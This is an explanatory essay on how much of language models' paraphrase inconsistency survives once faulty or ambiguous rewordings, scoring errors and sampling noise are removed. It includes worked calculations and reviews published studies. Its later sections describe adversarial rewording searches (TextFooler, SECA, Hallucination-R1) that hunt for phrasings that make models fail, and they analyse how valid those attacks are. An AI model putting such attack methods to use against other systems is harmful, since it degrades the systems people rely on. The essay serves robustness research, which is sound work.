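# How much paraphrase inconsistency in language models remains after faulty and ambiguous rewordings are removed

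## What can make a model's answer change when a question is reworded?

Researchers usually measure what a language model knows with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Most benchmarks word each question in only one way, but people who use the models may word it however they like. Researchers therefore also test models by rewording each benchmark question several times, giving the model every version and counting how often its answer changes. The original version of a question is its canonical wording, and the reworded versions are paraphrases. An answer flip is a change in the model's answer, or in its correctness, between two wordings of the same question.

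Sometimes an answer flips because the model reacts to the surface of a sentence and misses its meaning. But a flip can also come from a fault in the rewording, the original question or the scoring, or from chance. The raw count of flips includes all of these, so a high count alone doesn't show that a model is missing the meaning.

### How a paraphrase test runs

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models using a fairly typical design. They took factual questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA and mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, with a hint each time to restructure the sentence or change its tone. Other teams give different instructions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) told their generator to avoid negations, and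 they kept multiple-choice answer options in the original order so that only the question's phrasing varied.

Faghih and colleagues then discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, because a near-copy would not test the effect of rewording. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the two versions were interchangeable, and a smaller model checked that each followed logically from the other. The models under test answered every remaining version with deterministic decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. For mathematics, the scoring program treated equal numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. For factual questions, a panel of four models labelled each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers counted flips only after these steps.

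Comparing accuracy before and after rewording hides most of the changes in a model's answers. On TruthfulQA, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the canonical wordings and by majority vote across the paraphrases, yet its label differed between the two on 23.1% of the questions. Answers that became correct offset those that stopped being correct, and some labels changed only between a wrong answer and no attempt, which doesn't affect accuracy.

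### One question, five causes

Suppose a model correctly answers 17 June when asked, "Ana borrows a library book on 3 June for 14 days, not counting the day she borrows it. On what date is it due?"

Now suppose someone rewords the ending as "On what date does it become overdue?" and the model replies 18 June. That is correct, because a book due on the 17th is overdue from the 18th, but the answer key still has 17 June, so the test records a flip. The rewording is an invalid paraphrase because it changes what the question asks, so a different answer may be correct. Small errors like this occur in real test sets. In *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026), GPT-4o reworded theorems from a library of computer-checked mathematics. One theorem states that a number that divides both m and n also divides their sum. GPT-4o's version said that the number divides the sum "exactly when" it divides both m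 and n, which is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. Models that correctly rejected this version were marked wrong. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a test of models that read chest X-rays, excludes pairs such as "Is there X?" and "Can X be ruled out?", because a model that answers yes to the first and no to the second is consistent.

A rewording can also make a clear question ambiguous without turning it into a different question. Such a rewording should be counted as invalid, because it too allows a second correct answer. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark for scientific data analysis, scores its paraphrases separately for equivalence and ambiguity. Between 62% and 96% of them were equivalent, depending on which model wrote them.

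Without the phrase "not counting the day she borrows it", the canonical wording becomes an ambiguous item, a question that careful readers can reasonably answer in more than one way. Some libraries count the first day, which makes the book due on 16 June instead of 17 June. If the model answers 17 June to this version and 16 June to a faithful paraphrase of it, both answers are defensible, though one might still want the model to settle on one reading or mention that there are two.

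Scoring errors can make an answer seem to change even when the reworded question is sound. If the model replies "the 17th of June" and the scoring program accepts only the exact string "17 June", a right answer is marked wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes this rigid matching and also log-likelihood scoring, in which the program compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options instead of checking what it writes. The paper's experiments vary the instructions and answer format around a question, not the question itself, but the same errors should occur with reworded questions, since a new wording often changes how the model phrases its reply. Other replies fit no label, such as "Yes, there is no pneumothorax" (air around the lung). Sadanandan and Behzadan dropped between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses, depending on the model, including replies like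 this one. Dropping them avoids assigning a wrong label, but it also removes hedged replies, which could well be the ones where phrasing matters most.

Sampling noise can also change the answer. A model given the canonical question twice may answer 17 June and then 16 June, because in ordinary use it picks each next word partly at random. Deterministic decoding removes most of this variation, but one reply per wording still can't show whether the model reliably changes its answer or was almost equally likely to give either answer all along. Thomas and Thomas therefore drew eight replies to each wording with random sampling on. They counted a flip as systematic if at most a quarter of the replies to the paraphrase were correct, and as stochastic if the proportion was between a quarter and three quarters.

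The last of the five causes is true brittleness, the only one that reveals a weakness in how the model handles wording. For example, the paraphrase might be "For a 14-day loan that starts on 3 June, leaving out the day of borrowing, when must Ana return the book?" The question is clear, the rewording is valid, and the scorer reads the reply correctly, but the model answers 16 June every time.

### Flips that two auditors could classify differently

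These causes are harder to separate than the library example suggests. Thomas and Thomas report what looks like a very clear case of brittleness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed that the square root of any real number x is at least zero, then denied the same inequality with its sides swapped, that zero is at most the square root of x.

The statement is true in the theorem library, whose conventions assign the value zero to the square root of a negative number. In school mathematics, however, −4 has no real square root, so a careful reader could call the statement false or ill-formed. One auditor could therefore classify the question as ambiguous. Another could answer that both wordings are equally ambiguous, so the ambiguity cannot explain why the model's answer changed between them. The second argument seems stronger, though a rule that removes every ambiguous question would remove this one too.

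Ordinary English causes the same problem. In MathCheck, an older benchmark that Thomas and Thomas audited, a paraphrase changed "four times as old as" to "four times more than". They class this as an error because "four times more than b" strictly means 5b. But many speakers use it to mean 4b, and the models in the audit still gave the answer in the key.

Whether a paraphrase counts as valid depends on the auditor's rule. Faghih and colleagues ask whether two questions are interchangeable. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, use a looser rule, under which a paraphrase passes if it keeps the correct label, contradicts nothing in the context and fits the situation described. "The man saved 10% with a coupon" may therefore replace "The man got a discount", although it contains more information. Four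 validators who applied this rule to 100 paraphrases agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The two annotators who checked 30 items for Thomas and Thomas reached only 0.47 and had to resolve their differences of interpretation by discussion. The material differed, so these figures can't show which rule is applied more consistently, but they do mean that any count of invalid paraphrases depends partly on the auditor's judgement.

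### Three ways to count flips

Published figures use at least three measures, and they can differ several-fold on the same replies.

- The per-paraphrase flip rate is the share of all paraphrases whose answer differs from the canonical answer.
- The mismatch rate is the share of questions whose canonical answer differs from the majority answer across paraphrases.
- The any-flip rate is the share of questions on which at least one paraphrase gives a different result.

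Suppose a test has 100 questions with eight paraphrases each, and 16 of the 800 paraphrases flip the model's answer. The per-paraphrase rate is 2% however those flips are spread across the questions, but the other two rates depend on the spread.

| Where the 16 flips fall | Per-paraphrase flip rate | Mismatch rate | Any-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each on 16 questions | 2% | 0% | 16% |
| All eight paraphrases of 2 questions | 2% | 2% | 2% |

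The any-flip rate also grows with the number of paraphrases, which I'll write as k below.

 Let f be the probability that a single paraphrase flips the answer. A paraphrase leaves the answer alone with probability 1 − f, and if the paraphrases act independently, all k of them do so with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of at least one flip is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 2%, the same model has an any-flip rate of 2% on one paraphrase, about 8% on four, about 15% on eight and about 33% on twenty.

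Independence is only an approximation, because flips tend to cluster on the same questions. Thomas and Thomas tested this by shuffling each model's right and wrong marks across all items 10,000 times. The share of theorems that a model got right in every wording was about nine points higher in the real data than in the shuffled data. So for a given f, the formula will usually give too high a figure. The growth with more paraphrases is still real, though. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that an older model, Llama-2-70B-chat, scored 29.2 on its worst paraphrase when there was only one, 14.0 when there were five and 9.4 when there were eleven, with each further paraphrase lowering the score by less than the one before.

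The name a study gives its measure doesn't reliably show which measure it used. Sadanandan and Behzadan define their flip rate as an any-flip rate, but they use the term "per-paraphrase flip rates" in the caption of their main results table. Faghih and colleagues report a "non-determinism rate", the share of questions that get at least two distinct labels across their set of wordings. The set includes the canonical wording, so this is also an any-flip rate. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, it is 15% in their main results, but the more detailed rates in their appendix imply about 26%. The mismatch rate for the same model and benchmark is 3.1%, so the choice of measure changes the reported rate by a factor of about five or more.

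A pairwise measure does not depend on k. Srikanth and colleagues estimate the probability that a model's answers to two wordings of one problem are both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, this probability is the average of θ² + (1 − θ)² over all problems. Two models with the same 80% accuracy can therefore score differently. A model that is right on 80% of the wordings of every problem scores 0.68, while one that is right on every wording of 80% of the problems and wrong on every wording of the rest scores 1. On 500 questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that a pairwise disagreement rate ranked their models in the same order as the any-flip rate. Model rankings may therefore be safer to compare across studies than the rates themselves.

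### The surviving share

The surviving share is the fraction of a model's inconsistency rate that remains after an audit. It equals the rate after faulty or ambiguous material is removed, divided by the rate before. For example, if a test has 500 paraphrases and the model's answer flips on 50 of them, the rate is 10%. If an auditor removes 40 invalid paraphrases, 20 of which had flipped the answer, 30 flips remain among 460 paraphrases. The rate is then 6.5%, so the surviving share is 65%.

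The surviving share compares the flip rates before and after removal, so it differs from the fraction of flips that remain, which is 30 of 50, or 60%. The 20 removed paraphrases that had not flipped also counted in the original rate and lowered it. The difference is small here but can be large. If the auditor had removed 200 paraphrases to eliminate the same 20 flips, the remaining rate would be 30 out of 300, or 10%, the same as before removal. The surviving share would then be 100%, even though two fifths of the flips were gone. If the removed paraphrases flip less often than the rest, the share rises above 100%.

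Deleting paraphrases can also lower the any-flip rate simply because each question then has fewer chances to flip, while the denominator, the number of questions, may not change. At f = 2%, cutting the paraphrases per question from eight to four lowers the rate from about 15% to about 8%, so only about half the inconsistency appears to survive, even if every deleted paraphrase was sound. Some real filters remove nearly this many. When Faghih and colleagues required a second model to agree that each GSM8K paraphrase was equivalent, the average number per question fell from 8.4 to 7.3 with one second judge and to 4.4 with another. A fair comparison would measure how far the rate falls when the same number of paraphrases is deleted at random.

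Deleting an ambiguous question also deletes all its paraphrases, which reduces the denominators for both questions and paraphrases. The inconsistency that remains is an upper limit on true brittleness within the cleaned test, because removing bad questions and bad rewordings doesn't remove scoring error or sampling noise.

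## How often does a rewording change the question?

People who check machine-written paraphrases usually reject fewer than one in ten for changing the meaning, but the rate varies widely with the type of rewording and how strict the checkers are. Even a low rate matters, because an invalid paraphrase is probably much more likely than a valid one to change a model's answer. If 5% of the paraphrases in a test are invalid, they can cause more than a third of the changed answers.

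### Human and machine checks

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gave native speakers an unusually explicit rule for judging paraphrases. They had to reject any that flipped a negation, changed a number or a name, reversed a comparison, swapped subject and object, or added or omitted anything else that altered the claim. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) required only that the correct answer stay the same and that the question still contain the information needed to find it. A language model judged 100 examples for each combination of benchmark and type of change, and 99.8% of them passed.

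That figure is a poor guide to paraphrases because it also covers typos, extra spaces and other changes that could hardly alter a question. GPT-4o also wrote the paraphrases and served as the machine judge of them. If it misread a question while rewording it, it could easily make the same mistake while judging.

Human judges have generally found more faults. For *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students judged each of 500 pairs made from 100 TruthfulQA questions, and the majority vote was used. The paper reports three consistency rates from these judgements, ranging from 83% to 98%. Faghih and colleagues report human agreement above 92% on every dataset, over about 1,250 pairs.

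Two annotators can have similar pass rates and still reject different paraphrases. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), one annotator passed 95% of the paraphrases and the other passed 91%. Since 98.5% of the paraphrases passed with at least one annotator, 87.5% must have passed with both, and the annotators disagreed about the other 11%. The invalid rate is therefore 1.5% if both annotators must reject a paraphrase, and 12.5% if one rejection is enough.

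Overall, these annotators agreed on 89% of the paraphrases, but two people who passed 95% and 91% of the items at random would agree on about 87%. Their kappa is therefore only about 0.16. They mostly disagreed about which paraphrases were bad. This doesn't mean they were careless, because kappa tends to be low when almost everything passes.

Some checks are also very small. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParaEval, a scoring method that rewords only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. Two fluent speakers among the authors judged 20 paraphrases in English and 20 in Spanish. They agreed on every item, accepting 19 of the English paraphrases and all 20 of the Spanish ones.

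The one failure was in the question "Which two terms are used to describe weather?" The option "wind direction and amount of erosion" became "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The content is the same, but the new version is no longer two terms, so it doesn't fit the question.

A sample of 20 is too small to estimate a low error rate precisely. If 10% of the Spanish paraphrases were faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain no faulty ones about 12% of the time.

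### Awkward paraphrases and invalid ones

Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger check in *Say It Another Way*. They built AUGMENT, which generates paraphrases of a chosen type and then filters them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 reworded short scenes from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, by changing only the prepositions, substituting synonyms, switching between active and passive voice, making the style more formal, or converting the text to African American English. Two annotators judged each of 4,452 results, and a third broke ties.

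They rejected between 8% and 67% of the paraphrases, depending on the type and the generator. But they required a paraphrase to follow the generator's instructions and sound natural as well as keep the original meaning. When counting flips, only a change of meaning can make a paraphrase invalid. Calling a bar a "drinking establishment", for example, is awkward but describes the same place.

The paper reports the share of errors that were changes of meaning. Multiplying that share by the rejection rate gives the proportion of all paraphrases that the annotators rejected for changing the meaning. In the table, GPT-4o's figure comes first and DeepSeek's second.

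| Type of rewording | Rejected for any reason | Rejected for changed meaning | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 18% / 35% | 2% / 2% | 0.76 / 0.92 |
| Synonyms | 23% / 38% | 9% / 20% | 0.23 / 0.16 |
| Active or passive voice | 67% / 62% | 21% / 11% | 0.51 / 0.33 |
| Formal style | 8% / 11% | 2% / 4% | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| African American English | 28% / 24% | 0% / 1% | 0.45 / 0.59 |

The rates of changed meaning range from zero to about 21%, so a single rate for all machine paraphrases would not be very informative. These rates may be slightly low, because the error categories add up to 100%, and a paraphrase that both broke an instruction and changed the meaning presumably counts under only one of them. The synonym figures are the least certain, because the first two annotators agreed barely more than expected by chance. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural,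 but some were about meaning. For instance, only one annotator accepted "avoided a lot of work" as a paraphrase of "missed a lot of work".

A change of meaning doesn't always change the correct answer. In one scene, two people interview a candidate "for a software company", which DeepSeek reworded as "from a software company". The new phrase suggests a different employer, but a question about the two interviewers would probably have the same answer. The share of paraphrases that allow a different correct answer could therefore be lower than the table suggests.

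Automatic filters did not reliably catch faulty paraphrases. Chataigner and colleagues built filters from similarity scores, fluency scores and grammatical rules, and tuned them against human judgements. Of the paraphrases the filters accepted, annotators had rejected a third of those using synonyms and 57% of those changing the grammatical voice. Many of the rejected paraphrases were just awkward or did not follow the instructions, but the filters also accepted "the family for young kids" as a version of "the family with young kids", which changes the meaning.

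### An audit of 400 generated rewordings

Faulty rewordings can also make a model look more consistent than it is. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models reason without showing their steps, partly by measuring how often a model gave the same answer after a rewording. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, reword each of 200 questions twice, and then they audited all 400 rewordings. The questions came in equal parts from GSM8K, the yes-or-no benchmark StrategyQA, single-step arithmetic and simple factual lookup.

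The audit compared the numbers in each rewording with those in the original. They differed in 13 cases (3.25%), but the quantities were equivalent in all 13, as when "a decade" became "10 years". Singh and colleagues conclude that changes in meaning are rare.

However, comparing numbers can't reveal a lost negation, a swapped name or a reversed comparison. The false "exactly when" theorem in FormInv and the "four times more than" problem in MathCheck would both pass, because neither error changes a number. The audit is therefore good evidence that the small model preserved quantities, but much weaker evidence that it preserved the relations between them.

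Six rewordings, or 1.5%, stopped in the middle of a sentence. All six came from GSM8K, which has the longest questions, so the rate there was 6%. The likely cause is the limit of 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) on each rewording. A word problem that loses its ending may lose the question, and the model's answer could then change for reasons other than phrasing.

Repeated rewordings were far more common. The generator produced the same rewording twice for 138 of the 200 questions (69%), so the second one was not a new test of whether the model's answer would change. For eight of the 50 GSM8K questions, the rewordings were byte-for-byte identical, which guaranteed a consistent result under deterministic decoding.

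These eight questions lowered the measured inconsistency by about a sixth. On the other 42, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B gave a different answer to 21% of the rewordings, averaged over the study's three prompts. Including the eight, whose rewordings were copies and so could not change the answer, lowers that average to about 17.6%.

### Paraphrases written with sight of the answer

One way to make rewordings less likely to change the question is to show the paraphrasing model the correct answer and require every rewording to have that same answer. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) compares paraphrases written with and without this method. Llama-3.1-70B reworded questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark with short factual answers. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, then answered each version using retrieved Wikipedia passages, without seeing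 the correct answer.

| Version of the questions | Exact match | Word overlap (F1) | Correct answer appears anywhere in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.0 | 44.1 | 42.0 |
| Paraphrased with sight of the answer | 36.4 | 43.5 | 42.4 |
| Paraphrased without it | 27.4 | 36.1 | 35.4 |

The paper attributes the lower scores in the last row to drift. In its example, the original question is about a person's nationality, and the correct answer is "American". When the paraphrasing model wasn't given that answer, it changed nationality to "ethnic background". An American's ethnic background might be Irish or Korean, so a correct reply to the new question would count as wrong.

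Answer leakage is another possible explanation. If the paraphrasing model can answer the question, it might include the answer in the rewording, though the paper reports no such cases. The new wording could also hint at the answer or lead the search system to a better passage.

Knowing the answer could also help the model keep the answer's expected form when it rewords the question. "Which country was she from?" might be answered "United States", which a strict scorer would mark wrong if the key has "American". The table gives some support to this idea, since the gap between the two kinds of paraphrase is 9.0 points by exact match but 7.0 points when the correct answer may appear anywhere in the reply.

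If leakage were strong, paraphrases written with the answer visible should score higher than the original questions. They didn't on HotpotQA, although hints could have offset some harm from the rewording. On another benchmark, TriviaQA, Qwen-2.5-3B scored higher on these paraphrases (46.3) than on the originals (42.0), but Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly lower (55.0 versus 56.0). A real hint should have helped both models, and the paper gives no error bars, so the Qwen result may be chance.

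A rewording can also make a question easier even when its writer has not seen the answer. Singh and colleagues found one that replaced "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" with "the remaining 3", so the model no longer had to subtract. Romanou and colleagues found that machine paraphrases did little harm to accuracy in most of the models they tested, and occasionally improved it. They suggest that a language model may simplify questions when it rewrites them, by standardising the language.

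The size of the HotpotQA gap is another reason to doubt that drift explains all of it. A fall from 36.4 to 27.4 is a loss of about a quarter of the correct answers. If invalid paraphrases caused the whole loss, and were equally common on easy and hard questions, at least a quarter of the paraphrases would have to be invalid. Human judges have nearly always reported lower rates. Llama-3.1-70B may have drifted unusually often, or human judges may be too willing to accept changes like "ethnic background" for "nationality". I suspect drift explains much of the gap and more helpful wording explains some of it, but accuracy scores alone can't separate the two.

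### The invalid share among flips

The invalid rate is the share of all paraphrases in a test that are invalid. Estimating how much they distort a sensitivity figure requires their share of the paraphrases that flip the model's answer, which can be much larger.

Let v be the proportion of paraphrases that are invalid. Let g be the probability that an invalid paraphrase flips the answer, and b the probability that a valid one does. A randomly chosen paraphrase is invalid and causes a flip with probability vg. It is valid and causes a flip with probability (1 − v)b. The invalid share among flips is the first of these divided by their sum:

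vg / (vg + (1 − v)b)

Suppose 5% of paraphrases are invalid (v), and the model's answer flips on 60% of the invalid paraphrases (g) and 5% of the valid ones (b). Out of 1,000 paraphrases, the 50 invalid ones cause 30 flips and the 950 valid ones cause 47.5 on average. Invalid paraphrases are only 5% of the test but cause about 39% of the flips. Removing them lowers the measured flip rate from 7.75% to 5%, so about 65% of the measured rate remains.

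The same result is easier to see as odds. The odds that a flip comes from an invalid paraphrase are

v / (1 − v) × g / b

Here there is one invalid paraphrase for every 19 valid ones, but an invalid paraphrase is 12 times as likely to cause a flip. Invalid paraphrases therefore cause 12 flips for every 19 caused by valid ones, which is again about 39% of all flips.

The next table keeps g at 60% and varies the other two quantities.

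| Flip rate on valid paraphrases (b) | 1% invalid | 5% invalid | 10% invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 24% | 40% |
| 5% | 11% | 39% | 57% |
| 2% | 23% | 61% | 77% |
| 1% | 38% | 76% | 87% |

Invalid paraphrases cause a larger share of flips as b falls. If 5% of paraphrases are invalid, they cause half of all flips when b is about 3.2%, and more than half when b is lower. A test set that is accurate enough for a model that flips often may therefore greatly overstate the flip rate of one that rarely does.

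The invalid share also depends on g, and the 60% used here is only an illustration. g should depend on how serious the faults are. If they are mostly like "from a software company", an invalid paraphrase may be only slightly more likely to flip the answer than a valid one. With g at 10%, the invalid share in the worked case falls from 39% to under 10%. If most of the faults are like "ethnic background", g could be well above 60%.

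Uncertainty about v has an equally large effect. The judgments of the two annotators in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* allow an invalid rate of either 1.5% or 12.5%. With g at 60% and b at 5%, invalid paraphrases would account for about 15% of the flips at the first rate and about 63% at the second. A check that finds one fault in 20 paraphrases is even less precise. Its 95% confidence interval for the invalid rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%, so invalid paraphrases could account for anywhere from under 2% to about 80% of the flips.

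## What happens when rewordings are chosen because they change the answer?

Some researchers look for rewordings that make a model fail and keep only those. This shows how badly a model can do, but it also adds many invalid paraphrases to the test, because rewording a question often changes its correct answer.

In the earlier example, 5% of the paraphrases were invalid. If a researcher kept only those that changed the model's answer, about 39% of the resulting test would be invalid, even though the generator made no more mistakes. This share would be higher for a more consistent model.

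### Word swaps that fool sentiment classifiers

Researchers ran into this problem several years ago with text classifiers, models that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Programs called attacks replaced words with supposed synonyms until the classifier changed its label.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave crowdworkers the same task. The crowdworkers replaced single words in 170 film reviews and saw the classifier's response after each change. Their instructions were to preserve the meaning and grammar. Their edits changed the classifier's label for 49% of the reviews, and other people then rated the sentiment of every edited review. The table compares their edits with those of two automated attacks, Genetic and BAE.

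| Source of the edits | Kept the sentiment, when the label changed | Kept the sentiment, when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 58% | 90% |
| Genetic | 86% | 98% |
| BAE | 82% | 97% |

Roughly a quarter of all the crowdworkers' edits altered the sentiment, but 42% of the successful ones did. The same people wrote all the edits under the same instructions, so the difference comes from selecting the successful ones.

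Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, with 378 participants and nine automated attacks. Participants gave the original label to 72% of the altered texts that had fooled a classifier. They also disagreed with the original label on 11% of unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on the altered texts.

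The results for single attacks ranged from 55% to 88%. BAE had the lowest, far below the 82% in the table above. One likely reason is that Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, while Mozes and colleagues used whole reviews, where the remaining text can make up for a bad swap. In one review, the TextFooler attack changed "dullest movies" to "neatest movies", and raters still scored the review as very negative. Many benchmark questions are a single sentence, so readers have less context to help them recover from a wrong word.

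A much harsher estimate comes from a calculation in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), which found that 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT, a widely used language model of the time, did not preserve meaning. Crowdworkers rated individual word swaps, and only 24% of those made by TextFooler, one of the attack methods, reached the chosen threshold, roughly "somewhat agree" that the meaning was the same. An attack counted as valid only if every swap in it was valid, so an attack with three swaps had a 0.24³ chance of being valid, or about 1.4%. Averaged over the number of swaps TextFooler's attacks actually made, the chance was about 4%.

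In contrast, readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave the original label to 86% of TextFooler's texts. Most of the gap is probably because Hauser and colleagues required the same meaning, while Dyrmishi and colleagues required only the same label. The same label is enough for counting a sentiment classifier's mistakes, since a clumsy review can still be clearly positive. But a small change to a name or a relation in a factual question can change the correct answer, so neither figure can be applied to question answering.

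### Stricter rules for the search

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues tried to make an attack produce only valid edits. Human judges had given TextFooler's edits an average of 3.28 out of 5 for preserving meaning, where 4 meant "agree". One edit turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

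Morris and colleagues raised the minimum similarity score for each swapped word from 0.5 to 0.9, raised the minimum for the whole text to 0.98 and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate on BERT fell sharply, and the average score for meaning rose to about 4 on the three review datasets that people rated.

| Dataset | Success before | Success after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 16% |
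| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 12% |
| SNLI (logical inference) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 8% |
| MNLI (logical inference) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 16% |

The last column reflects both the removal of bad examples and a harder search, so it can't be read simply as a surviving share. The program applied the stricter rules at every step, so it had fewer swaps to try and could not pass through a rejected wording to reach a valid one. The rules also blocked valid swaps. Hauser and colleagues point out that people accepted some swaps that scored below the new thresholds.

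Deleting the invalid examples from the original results would have the opposite fault, undercounting the cases where a valid edit could fool the classifier. The original program stopped as soon as it fooled the classifier, so it may have stopped at an invalid edit when a valid one was available. Measuring the surviving share accurately would require people to judge each success, and the search to continue whenever they rejected one.

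The word-similarity threshold contributed far more to the fall than the search method, which doesn't seem to explain much of it. Without the threshold, success on Rotten Tomatoes returned from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas dropping the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%. When Morris and colleagues kept the strict rules but searched more thoroughly, success rose only to 12.0%, even though the search queried the classifier over 160 times as often.

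Mozes and colleagues' ratings also suggest that the fall is much larger than changed labels would explain. They ran TextFooler with its original settings on IMDB reviews, and it fooled a similar classifier 99% of the time. Removing only the edits that changed the sentiment leaves 93% of those successes, compared with 16% in the table. The 93% is slightly too high because it leaves out reviews that raters scored as exactly neutral, but this could hardly account for such a large difference.

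Selecting rewordings that fool several models probably increases the share that are invalid, even though the rule seems to improve quality. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) sent an automatically generated example to human checkers only if it fooled three models. An edit that exploits a quirk of one model often won't affect another, but an edit that reverses the meaning should change the answer of any competent model. The rule therefore favours invalid edits, which the human check has to remove. To pass that check, an example needed at least four of five annotators to agree on the original label. The paper reports that around 90% of generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators, so the figure includes ambiguous examples as well as invalid ones.

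### Language models as checkers

Newer search methods reword the whole question and use a language model to check that the meaning is the same. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4.1-nano to propose rewordings and keeps those that make a chosen wrong answer more likely. GPT-4.1-mini then compares each of these with the original question, and the best rewordings that pass become the starting point for the next round.

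Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of 0.00 on three models, but they measured it with the same checker that had approved the rewordings. When two people judged a sample, one accepted only 77% of the pairs that the checker had passed, and the other 68%. The checker never rejected a pair that either person accepted, so its only mistakes were passing invalid rewordings. These percentages are rough, because the published scores are consistent with a sample of only 52 pairs, 31 of which the checker passed.

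The main result would probably hold after the correction. Qwen-2.5-7B gave a wrong answer with a faulty explanation at least once in 30 tries on 10% of the original questions and 37% of the reworded ones. If 23% to 32% of those reworded cases were invalid, the 37% would fall to between 25% and 29%, still well above the 10% for the original questions.

A detailed rule does not show how well a checker applies it. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a checker instructed to require that each question entail the other and that both have the same correct answer. Liang and colleagues used nearly identical criteria, and their checker still passed pairs that people rejected.

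### A paraphraser trained to cause errors

*Hallucination-R1* trains a small model to write paraphrases that make other models fail. In the final stage of training, the small model earns a reward only if DeepSeek-V3 judges that its rewording keeps the meaning and another model then answers it incorrectly. This encourages difficult wordings, but also changes of meaning that DeepSeek-V3 misses. DeepSeek-V3 also judges equivalence in the final test.

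The test uses only questions that a model answers correctly in their canonical wording. The single-rewrite error rate is the share of these questions for which one paraphrase passes the judge and the model answers it incorrectly. The worst-of-five rate is the share for which this happens with at least one of five paraphrases.

| Benchmark | GPT-5, single rewrite | GPT-5, worst of five | Qwen2.5-7B, single rewrite | Qwen2.5-7B, worst of five |
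|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 9.9% | 26.0% | 36.8% | 73.7% |
| PopQA | 8.3% | 17.6% | 37.3% | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 6.2% | 14.6% | 45.5% | 85.8% |

GPT-5's worst-of-five rates are 2.1 to 2.6 times its single-rewrite rates. An increase is expected with more paraphrases per question. If the five paraphrases acted independently, the worst-of-five rate on TruthfulQA would be about 27% instead of 14.6%.

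In the human check of 500 TruthfulQA pairs described earlier, people accepted 83% of single rewrites, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% across the whole benchmark. If the sample is typical, DeepSeek-V3 accepted at least 4.5 invalid rewrites in every 100. GPT-5 failed on 6.2 in every 100, so invalid rewrites could account for most of its errors if nearly all of them changed the answer. If 60% did, they would account for about 2.7 of those 6.2 errors, or more than two fifths. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.5 invalid rewrites in every 100 would account for at most a tenth of the errors.

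The worst-of-five rate is even less reliable. If each of the five paraphrases has a 4.5% chance of being invalid but passed by the judge, about 20% of questions would have at least one such paraphrase. That is more than the 14.6% of questions that GPT-5 failed.

These calculations are rough. The 83% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the judge might be as strict as people are, or considerably laxer. Two other language models accepted 84% and 86% of the rewrites, so there is little sign that the paraphraser had learned to exploit DeepSeek-V3 in particular. But the human check used randomly drawn questions. To find how many of GPT-5's errors are genuine, people would have to judge the rewrites that made it fail.

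Training the paraphraser may matter less than the instructions it received. With one rewrite per question, DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training, made Qwen2.5-7B fail on 50.8% of the TruthfulQA questions, compared with 45.5% for the trained paraphraser. But DeepSeek-V3 also judged which paraphrases were acceptable, and it accepted more of its own than of the trained paraphraser's. Among accepted paraphrases, the failure rate was about 52% for both.

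Even so, 52% is not an ordinary flip rate, because both paraphrasers were prompted to expose weaknesses in the answering model, with suggestions such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. The search for difficult wordings can therefore begin before anyone has tested a model.

### A benchmark of inconsistent questions

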